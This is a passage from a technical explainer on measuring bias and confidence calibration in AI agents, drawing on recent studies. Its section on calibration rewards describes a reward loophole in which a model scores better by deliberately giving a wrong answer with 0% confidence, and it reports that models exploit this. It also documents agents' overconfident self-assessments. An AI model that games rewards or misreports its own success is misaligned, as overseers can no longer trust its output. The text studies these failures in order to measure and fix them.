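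Models can infer a candidate's ethnicity and gender from a résumé even without a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, including languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. The models they tested had F1 scores of at least 0.925 for identifying ethnicity and 0.911 for gender. Gemini 3 Flash's score for ethnicity stayed high as the researchers removed other clues, then fell to 0.130 when they removed languages.

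Deleting the languages may solve less of the problem than this result suggests. Chen and Xiao (2026) point out in *Beyond the Name* that the test removed languages last, so it never showed what the other clues reveal on their own. They gave 620 résumés the same language entry and varied only a section on community work and interests. Nine open models identified the right group, out of five, 76% of the time on average. The models were always right when the clue was explicit, but when it was subtle, their success ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

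Recognising a candidate's background doesn't always affect the decision. Tan and colleagues found that models favoured résumés with clues typical of Chinese and Caucasian men. Chen and Xiao found that scores for minority and Anglo résumés differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. An employer therefore needs to measure decisions on résumés that have the names removed but keep the other clues. Deleting every clue would also remove useful information, such as experience of running a community project.

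### Editing the model's internal representations

As a model reads text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. Karvonen and Marks tried to remove race and gender from these activations in four open models. For each layer, they:

1. Averaged the activations for examples from each of two groups, such as white and Black people.
2. Took the difference between the averages, which gives a direction in the activations that tracks race.
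3. Found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. Moved every activation to that midpoint whenever the model was running.

In symbols, if v is the activation, u is the direction (with length 1) and b is the midpoint:

new v = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the first one tracked race, averaging 1 for one group and 3 for the other. The fix would change an activation of (3.4, 5) to (2, 5), where 2 is midway between the two averages. The second number, which might represent the candidate's experience, stays the same.

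The researchers found the directions using short synthetic examples, then tested the edit on real résumés. Gaps of up to 11 points fell below 2.5, and usually below 1. The edit also reduced bias when the only clue was membership in a college's alumni group. It needed no retraining but had side effects. MMLU in the table is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the acceptance rates are for realistic prompts.

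| Model | MMLU score before and after | Candidates accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks mostly attribute the changes in acceptance rates to correcting bias. That is unlikely to explain all of the change in Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose 13.5 points after the edit. Raising one of two equal-sized groups to the other's level adds only half the gap to the average, so the race and gender gaps would have to total 27 points to account for the whole rise. With the description of Meta in the prompt, the largest racial gap in any of the four open models was 11 points, averaged over the instructions, and gender gaps were generally smaller. The edit probably made the model more lenient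 as well. MMLU doesn't test whether a model still picks qualified candidates, so an employer would have to check that separately.

Editing requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. It can also leave traces of what it is meant to remove. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), after the most thorough method replaced gender in Llama-2-7B's activations, a separate program could still recover the original gender with 63.3% accuracy, down from 78.1%. The method also reduced the accuracy of recovering a person's profession by 6.7 percentage points.

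A model that makes equal decisions may still have an internal racial signal that could affect them. A model tested in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) approved 32 of 100 applicants with white names and 31 of 100 otherwise identical applicants with Black names. When the researchers pushed activations in its middle layers towards the pattern for Black names, the model rejected almost all of the 32 white-named applicants it had approved. This push was strong and artificial, so ordinary text might never have the same effect, but the result is a good reason to repeat a bias test whenever the prompt changes.

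### Fine-tuning on balanced or matched data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Balancing the examples so that each group appears equally often may not be enough to remove bias. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), fine-tuning on survey data brought models' simulated answers closer to those of every ethnic group, but even the model fine-tuned on balanced data matched white participants best.

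In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead built 2,582 matched pairs of requests that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Cooking instructions shouldn't depend on the user's race, for example, but a list of notable female filmmakers should differ from a list of male ones. In the main experiment, they trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on pairs where the answer should stay the same, and tested it on pairs left out of training.

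The researchers first found that ordinary training for helpfulness made the model more biased. They used reinforcement learning, in which a second model, called a reward model, scored 16 answers to each request. The reward model gave slightly higher scores to answers tailored to the race or gender in the request, so the trained model learned to tailor its answers.

Their best fix compares the answers written for each group. For example, it changes the gendered words in answers written for men so that they refer to women. The reward model then scores these alongside the answers originally written for women, as responses to the same request. If the averages differ, the training adds a penalty:

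penalty = ½ (average score of women's answers − average score of converted men's answers)²

It also makes the comparison in the other direction. Scoring both sets against the same request matters because the reward model may give higher scores to everything written under one group's request.

Three language models judged the written answers for differences in substance, tone and assumed ability, and for needless comments about race or gender. The model with this fix scored best and was about as helpful as the one with ordinary training. But the fix only slowed the growth of bias, so the model was still more biased than before the helpfulness training. When the training also included requests where race or gender should matter, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was as large as with ordinary training. The model also got fewer questions right when the correct answer required treating groups differently.

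Each training run took about 30 hours on three GPUs. Training on all four data splits therefore takes about 360 GPU-hours per method, for a model far smaller than the leading ones.

### Having several agents review one another

Madigan and colleagues found that discussion between models usually narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women slightly but sometimes widened it a lot. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, offers an explanation for how a small bias can spread. Suppose each agent picks one of two options, worth +1 and −1, and m is the average of their choices. Agents follow the majority with strength J, start with a slight preference h, and choose with an amount of randomness T, which represents temperature. The average in the next round is:

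next m = tanh((J × m + h) / T)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. In an example with J = 1 and h = 0.05, the agents start evenly split. With T = 2, the average settles at about 0.05, so 52.5% of agents choose the favoured option. With T = 0.5, the preference grows every round, and after six rounds 98% of agents choose it. The change is more gradual in the small groups people use in practice.

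Okawa saw this pattern when ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discussed which shares to buy. At low temperatures, they agreed within one or two rounds on portfolios that leaned heavily towards US companies, and their returns suffered. Raising the temperature or mixing different kinds of agent weakened the effect. A low temperature can make a single agent steadier, but it could also make a group more biased. These experiments didn't measure racial or gender bias, so a company would still need to test its own group of agents on matched sets.

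*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which tested 23 small models, also found that debate used 2.3 to 4.1 times as many tokens as sampling nine separate answers and was no more accurate. Most of the extra tokens came from the models rereading the conversation. The cost in money can still be small. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) puts a debate of seven calls to Llama 3.1 8B at about a third of a cent per question.

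### When a gap closes for the wrong reason

The gap in selection rates can shrink simply because the agent rejects almost everyone. Karvonen and Marks had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet in one test because it turned down nearly every candidate when told to be highly selective. Suppose an agent selects 30% of one group and 20% of another, and after a fix it selects 3% and 2%. The gap falls from 10 points to 1, but the impact ratio is still 0.67. If the agent accepts everyone, as most models did in Chen and Xiao's shortlisting test, neither measure can reveal a preference.

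Refusals can also hide a gap between groups. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced names with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests, so they left the model out of that analysis. Suppose an agent receives 100 applications from each of two groups. It answers all 100 from the first group and selects 50, but answers only 50 from the second and selects 25. If the tester ignores refusals, the selection rate is 50% for both groups, even though the agent selected half as many people from the second group.

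Coarser scores can also make a gap disappear. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists its 1-to-10 scale as a limitation for this reason. If an agent gives two copies of a résumé 71.6 and 74.4 out of 100, both round to 7 out of 10. Rounding can also widen a small gap near a boundary, since 74.4 and 75.6 become 7 and 8. Keeping the same scale before and after the fix avoids confusing a change of scale with a change in bias.

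The answers a model is allowed to give matter just as much. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés, the apparent impact ratio was 0.39, far below the 0.80 threshold. The models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first. When they were allowed to declare a tie, seven of the nine models did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent bias disappeared. A developer who added a tie option along with a new instruction could easily credit the instruction with removing the bias.

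Finally, the test may not match the agent's job. An agent that writes advice, for example, needs a test of written advice. After ordinary helpfulness training, the model in Demir and colleagues' study showed less bias on BBQ, a multiple-choice test about stereotypes, but its written answers got worse on all four of the judges' criteria.

### Does treating groups equally cost accuracy?

If a name has nothing to do with a candidate's ability, ignoring it shouldn't make an agent less accurate. The loss of up to 3.7 points on MMLU was a side effect of editing the model. The most accurate model can also be the most even-handed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added demographic descriptions to medical exam questions, which changed 20.3% of the models' answers. MedGemma 27B had the highest accuracy, at 87.1%, and the lowest rate of changed answers, at 16.0%. Some of these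 changes may be run-to-run noise.

An agent does become less accurate when it ignores a difference that matters. Sex affects the risk of many diseases, for example, so a medical agent that ignored it would give worse advice. This is why Demir and colleagues labelled their pairs before training. Their labels are partly value judgements, and a company that copies the method will have to make its own judgements.

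### Why fairness criteria conflict

Matched sets show whether an agent treats the same case the same way. Testers can also compare an agent's mistakes across groups of real people, but some reasonable standards of fairness then conflict.

Suppose an insurer's agent flags claims that need investigation. The *base rate*, p, is the share of a group's claims that really need it. The *miss rate* is the share of those claims that the agent fails to flag, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless claims that it flags by mistake. All three are linked to precision, the share of flags that are correct:

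false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Take two groups with 1,000 claims each, a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that need investigation | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 240 |
| Mistaken flags | 100 | 60 |
| Harmless claims | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 60/700 = 0.086 |

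An honest customer in the first group is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in the second, even though both groups have the same precision and miss rate. The insurer could equalise the false-positive rates by flagging 140 harmless claims in the second group instead of 60. But if the miss rate stayed the same, precision in that group would fall to 240/380, or 0.63.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were more likely than white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

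Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They wanted the scores to match actual risks within each group. They also wanted people who go on to reoffend to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

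But fairness may not require all of these conditions. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. They are split at random between two rooms, and a program predicts each result from the label alone. The program seems perfectly fair, but its error rates and precision can differ between the rooms if one happens to have more coins that favour heads. Hedden concludes that calibration within each group is the only standard statistical criterion that fairness could require.

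The example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfair treatment. But each coin's chance of heads is known in the example, while an insurer doesn't know each claim's true risk. Its agent may make more mistakes about one group because it has worse information about them, so a difference in error rates is still worth investigating. The insurer should also decide which errors matter most before testing a fix. If a mistaken flag delays an honest customer's payment for months, the insurer might accept lower precision in one group to make false-positive rates more equal. A fix that only makes the agent ignore names could pass every matched-set test and still leave those rates at 0.20 and 0.086.

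## Scoring an agent's stated confidence

To score an agent's stated confidence, a tester collects a confidence figure and a grade for every run and compares the two.

### Ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to find out how confident an agent is is to ask. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked a second agent, running on the same model as the agent doing the work, to estimate the chance of success before, during and after 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before the work began, the second agent could read the request and the code but not run anything. During the work, it saw the first agent's steps up to the 25%, 50% and 75% points. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished code.

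An early estimate can save money by allowing a run that is likely to fail to be stopped, though a later estimate can draw on more evidence. The review afterwards cost $0.23 per task, or $0.52 when the reviewer was told to look for bugs first. Asking the working agent directly is cheaper. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had research agents attach a confidence score from 0 to 100 to every tool call, which adds only a few tokens per step.

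A tester can also run the task several times and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence figure. Eight runs cost about eight times as much as one, and the tester has no figure until they all finish. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) used a cheaper version that repeats single decisions instead of whole runs. It sends the model three rewordings of the same prompt and counts how many give the original answer. In a test with a small model, this took 4.32 times as many calls as answering once. A tester also can't use agreement to detect a mistake that the agent makes every time.

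The cheapest source of a confidence score is the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities needs no extra calls, but many commercial providers don't reveal them. The average also measures confidence in the wording as much as in the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but a model has to divide its probability between them. Adding up the logarithms instead of averaging them makes long outputs look less certain than short ones, so the measure can seem to predict failure just because long runs fail more often.

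### Calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score

If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the runs to which it gives 80% confidence will succeed. To calculate the *expected calibration error* (ECE), a tester sorts the runs into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. The gap for each bin is the difference between its average confidence and its success rate, ignoring the sign. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of runs in each bin:

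ECE = sum over bins of (runs in bin / all runs) × gap

*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks successes above failures. The usual measure is *AUROC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of a success and a failure

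An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 70 out of 100 runs. One, the constant agent, reports 70% confidence on every run. The other, the discerning agent, reports 95% on the runs that succeed and 30% on the runs that fail.

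| | Constant agent | Discerning agent |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.70 − 0.70 = 0 | 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125 |
| AUROC | 0.5 (every pair is tied) | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.30² = 0.029 |

The constant agent has perfect calibration, but a clerk who wanted to catch all its failures would have to check all 100 runs. With the discerning agent, the clerk could find every failure by checking only the 30 runs marked 30%. A developer who knows from past runs that 95% means success and 30% means failure can also correct the discerning agent's calibration with a simple conversion table. A table can't separate the constant agent's successes from its failures, because it would convert every 70% to the same new figure.

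Lin and colleagues describe a standard way to split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + p(1 − p)

Here the calibration error uses squared gaps, resolution measures how far the success rates at different confidence levels differ from the average, and p is the overall success rate. The constant agent's score is 0 − 0 + 0.21, and the discerning agent's is 0.029 − 0.21 + 0.21. The last term is a useful baseline because it is the score an agent would get by always reporting its overall success rate. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time can get a Brier score of 0.0475 by reporting 95% confidence every time, without distinguishing its successes from its failures. Comparing the Brier scores of agents with different success rates is therefore misleading unless each score is reported with its baseline.

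### How these scores mislead

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With all of the discerning agent's runs in one bin, the average confidence would be 75.5% and the success rate 70%, so the ECE would be 0.055 instead of 0.125. The agent is overconfident when it fails and underconfident when it succeeds, and these errors cancel in a wide bin. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can even change which method scores better.

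Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because a bin with few runs will show a gap by chance. If a perfectly calibrated agent's confidence is spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE will average about 0.10 with 100 tasks and 0.03 with 1,000. An ECE of 0.10 on a small test is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

AUROC becomes unreliable when there are few failures. If an agent succeeds on 95 tasks and fails on five, there are 475 success-failure pairs, but each failure accounts for a fifth of the score. If one of the five gets higher confidence than every success, the AUROC can't exceed 0.80. With no failures, it is undefined. It is also unreliable when there are few successes. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 27 of the 100 tasks in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, and the AUROC of its pre-task estimates has a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.78.

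Ties matter because agents often repeat round numbers. A formula that counts only the pairs in which the success has higher confidence than the failure gives an agent that always states the same confidence an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5, as if it had ranked every failure above every success. Rabanser and colleagues print this formula and describe it as equivalent to AUROC, which is true only when no success ties with a failure. Their software may well handle ties correctly, but anyone who copies the formula should add half a point for each tie. Agreement measures also produce many ties, since with Sethi's three rewordings the only possible scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

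An AUROC for a whole test also mixes the ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones with the ability to tell good runs from bad ones on the same task. Suppose an agent runs an easy task ten times, succeeds nine times and always reports 90% confidence. It then runs a hard task ten times, succeeds twice and always reports 20%. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.85, yet it can't tell a good run from a bad one on either task. Its confidence would help a manager decide which tasks to give it, but not which of its attempts to accept. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) therefore also calculates AUROC within tasks, comparing successful and failed runs of the same task, which would give 0.5 in this example.

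### Why long tasks are harder than single questions

A model that has just answered a question only has to judge that answer, but an agent partway through a task also has to allow for what its tools will return and what mistakes it has yet to make. However carefully it reasons, it can't predict some events, such as a website going down.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step gives the right confidence for the whole task only if the steps succeed or fail independently. In that case, twenty steps at 95% each give 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent's two steps depend on the same coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a 50% chance and so does the task, but multiplying gives 25%. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, each still has a 50% chance, but the task always fails. The product is wrong in both cases even though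 the confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying also ignores that real agents can recover from a failed step.

Li, Yu and colleagues found that an agent's early confidence estimates are much less useful when it later changes direction. They tested five open models on 646 questions, most of which required long web searches, and ran each question eight times. In one run, the agent looked for a school headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when it found a promising name, and its final answer was correct. Its early estimates were based on searches that it soon abandoned. On BrowseComp, the English web-search test, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs.

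Averaged over all models and tests, the AUROC of stated confidence was about 0.60 halfway through a run, below 0.70 when 90% of the steps were done, and 0.85 at the end. Asking for the agent's confidence in a separate call didn't change the pattern. On TerminalBench, where agents run commands on a computer, the halfway figure was higher, at 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. Commands can change files permanently, so agents switch plans less often and an early estimate is more likely to refer to the plan they finish with.

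A calibration result therefore has to include the step at which the tester asked for the agent's confidence. Lin and colleagues recommend measuring calibration separately at each checkpoint. In their tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, combining the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run. Stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a prediction based only on the step number.

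### How well agents predict their own success

In the confidence ratings that Rabanser and colleagues collected after each task, calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks in τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. The headline on the project's dashboard, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, is "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates", which fits the GAIA results better than the τ-bench results.

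Better accuracy could explain some of the gain in calibration. If an agent always reports 90% confidence and its success rate rises from 60% to 90%, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0, but its AUROC stays at 0.5 because its confidence still doesn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Rabanser and colleagues don't separate this effect from better self-assessment. Their τ-bench results also cover only the 26 tasks without known errors, so an agent with 80% accuracy would leave only about five tasks' worth of failures to compare.

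Kaddour and colleagues found severe overconfidence in three leading models of late 2025:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
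| AUROC after the task | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished code didn't help the reviewers tell good work from bad. Their AUROC was slightly lower after the task, but the intervals overlap heavily, so the drop could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raised the reviewers' confidence. For one task, the estimate was 45% beforehand because the agent didn't have the exact name of a browser setting, and it rose to 82% when the reviewer saw a neat patch that turned out to be wrong.

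All three models would have had better Brier scores if they had reported their average success rate as their confidence on every task. GPT-5.2-Codex's best score was 0.31, but reporting 35% every time would have scored 0.23 (lower is better). A company would need one round of testing to learn the average success rate.

Claude's growing doubts during the work were no more informative. Its average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed.

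Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but it lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad code. *Platt scaling*, which fits a curve to convert stated confidence into success rates, reduced the ECE to 0.01 without another prompt. It can't change the AUROC, because the curve keeps the runs in the same order. With an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled confidences were probably close to the average success rate, much like the constant agent's. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on bad code than on good, so spending the extra $0.29 per task may have added some real information.

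In a larger study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found similar overconfidence in all ten models they tested. They asked each model for a new confidence estimate after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only four models' estimates separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first step. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

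Seeing their failures only partly corrected the models' overconfidence. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave models nine programming tasks in a row, chosen so that each model could solve about half, and showed them the results of their attempts. Several models lowered their estimates, but on the ninth task all still put their chance of success above 50% on average. More information about the task may also help. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, agents' predictions of their own scores on scientific tasks were too high on average, but the error shrank when the instructions gave more detail.

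The AUROC of 0.85 for web research looks much better than these coding results. This may be partly because a research agent can see whether its sources support its answer, while the code reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study couldn't run the code. Some of the 0.85 may also come from recognising hard questions rather than bad runs. The research agents were still badly overconfident. Their final confidence averaged 65%, but their success rate was 31%, giving an ECE of 0.34. They are closer to the discerning agent than the constant one, so a conversion table would help them a lot.

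Li, Yu and colleagues also found that confidence stated at the end of a run beat token probabilities for every model on every test. For two of the models, they compared it with agreement across eight runs. On web-search questions, stated confidence was slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.92 compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for the best agreement measures, and it needs only one run instead of eight. Agreement did better only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

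### How training shapes confidence

Some overconfidence comes from the way developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. For example, two models might each be able to answer the same 60 questions out of 100. If one writes "I don't know" for the rest, it scores 60. If the other guesses the remaining 40 and gets four right, it scores 64, despite giving 36 wrong answers. Because most major benchmarks work this way, developers who train models to do well on them reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue for changing how these benchmarks score uncertainty, since a few separate tests for false statements won't outweigh them.

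Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has the same flaw. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on HotpotQA, and its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, so its calibration seemed to improve even though its stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. That ECE, along with its Brier score of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50, is what a model with that accuracy would get by reporting 100% confidence every time.

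Their alternative, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score from the reward for a correct answer:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

If the model has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². Reporting any other confidence would lower the expected reward, and choosing an answer that is more likely to be right always raises it.

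The reward for correctness is essential because, without it, a model can score better by failing deliberately. With the Brier part alone, a model with a 60% chance of being right scores −0.24 on average if it reports that confidence honestly, but it can get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards leave this loophole open and shows that models exploit it. Giving the Brier part more weight than the correct answer reopens the loophole. With double weight, an honest model with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average, which is still worse than the 0 it gets by failing deliberately. Replacing the Brier part with a logarithmic penalty also opens the loophole, even with a point for correctness.

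On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03, from 0.37 with ordinary training, and raised the AUROC to 0.69. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On maths problems, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy was almost the same, at 72.7% and 72.9%. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six question sets that the HotpotQA model hadn't trained on, the average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary training.

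Part of the gain came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, which helped increase the average response from 92 tokens to 249. Without the analysis, the RLCR model used 113 tokens and its ECE was 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

These were single questions, but Hathidara applied the idea to agents by comparing the confidence stated at each step with the final result of the run. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter model and worked through ALFWorld, a set of text-based household chores. Training the agent on its own live runs cut its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. Discrimination improved much less. Across four versions of the reward, AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a control that rewarded only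 the correct format. Each version had a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

Training on recorded runs seemed to work even better, raising AUROC from 0.46 to 0.85 on a simulated shopping site and from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld. But failed runs tend to be longer, so the step number alone helps predict failure. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.80 on the shopping site and 0.79 in ALFWorld. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained agent's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.81 on the shopping site and 0.63 in ALFWorld, while the untrained agent's was close to chance.

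The live agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and could often recognise them at the first step. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its new confidence would therefore be more useful for deciding which jobs to give to a person than for picking the best of several attempts. Larger models may respond differently, since they state confidence differently to begin with.

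## Using confidence to abstain, retry or escalate

When an agent's confidence is low, it can abstain, try again, or pass the task to a person or a stronger model. A good confidence measure doesn't guarantee that any of these will help much. The discerning agent from the previous section succeeded in 70 of 100 runs and was more confident in every success than in any failure. If it withholds the 30 low-confidence answers, every answer it gives is right, but it still gives only 70 right answers. Retrying the other 30 won't help if the agent can't do those tasks.

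Sethi therefore separates three claims about a confidence score:

- *Discrimination*: the score ranks successes above failures.
- *Selective prediction*: withholding low-scored answers raises accuracy among the rest.
- *Correction utility*: retrying low-scored answers repairs more of them than it spoils.

### Coverage and risk

*Coverage* is the share of tasks on which an agent acts instead of abstaining, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those tasks. A *risk-coverage curve* shows how selective risk changes with coverage.

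Suppose a shop's agent receives 100 refund requests. Each correct refund saves the shop $5 in staff time, each wrong one costs it $30, and staff handle any request the agent abstains on.

| Minimum confidence to act | Coverage | Successes | Errors | Risk | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 39 | 1 | 2.5% | $165 |
| 80% | 70% | 64 | 6 | 8.6% | $140 |
| 60% | 90% | 75 | 15 | 16.7% | −$75 |
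| None | 100% | 78 | 22 | 22.0% | −$270 |

A stricter cutoff lowers the risk, but it also lowers the number of successes, because abstaining never completes a task. The best cutoff depends on what an error costs. Acting on a group of requests pays if their success rate is above:

cost of an error / (cost of an error + value of a success) = 30 / (30 + 5) = 86%

The agent succeeds on 25 of the 30 requests with 80% confidence. That 83% success rate is below the current threshold, so the shop should leave these requests to staff. If a wrong refund cost only $10, the threshold would fall to 67% and the agent should handle them.

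Some papers report the *area under the risk-coverage curve*, which averages the risk over all levels of coverage. It is useful for comparing two confidence scores on the same answers, but not for comparing agents, because an agent that rarely fails gets a low area even if its confidence scores are useless.

Ties can also distort the curve. In one of Sethi's tests, the 30 highest-scored answers out of 50 were all correct, but the cutoff fell inside a group of eight answers with the same score. The perfect result depended on the order of the answers in the file. Breaking the tie at random gives an average accuracy of 99.2%, and the worst order gives 96.7%.

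### Abstaining when runs disagree

An agent can use disagreement between its runs as a sign that it should abstain. Mehta tested this signal on the 200 HotpotQA questions, running each of four models from 2024 and 2025 ten times per question. The best measure of disagreement for each model, such as the number of different action sequences, flagged wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78.

Mehta also used the saved runs to simulate an agent that answers only when three runs agree:

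| Model | One run | Majority vote of three | When all three agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

For three of the models, abstaining raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points, to 87% or 88%, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Abstaining also withholds many right answers. Out of 1,000 questions, a single run of GPT-5 would get about 796 right and 204 wrong. Abstaining would block about 138 of the errors and 310 of the right answers. A person who took over the 448 withheld questions would spend about 70% of their time on ones that GPT-5 would normally have got right.

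Voting barely helped because the agents tended to repeat their mistakes. An early wrong step often committed an agent to a wrong path. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the agent took nearly the same steps in every run and usually reached a wrong answer. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct, since Mehta judged that the grader had wrongly rejected about 30% of them on the hardest questions.

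Gemini 3 Pro gained almost nothing from the filter, although its failures were the easiest to detect. The filter compared final answers, but Gemini's best sign of failure was variety in its steps. Gemini was right 86.5% of the time on the 122 questions where ten runs produced at most two different action sequences. Answering only those questions gives 61% coverage, but identifying them takes ten runs per question instead of three. A company would have to test both signals on questions with known answers to find out which suits its agent.

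Mehta compared disagreement with stated confidence in three models, and disagreement also did better in all three, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74 against 0.48 to 0.55. Li, Yu and colleagues found that stated confidence did slightly better on web searches, so neither signal is always better.

Three runs cost Mehta about $0.03 to $0.15 per question. A company whose agent issues refunds would also need to run it on copies of the records, or compare the proposed refunds before issuing one.

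### What a conformal guarantee covers

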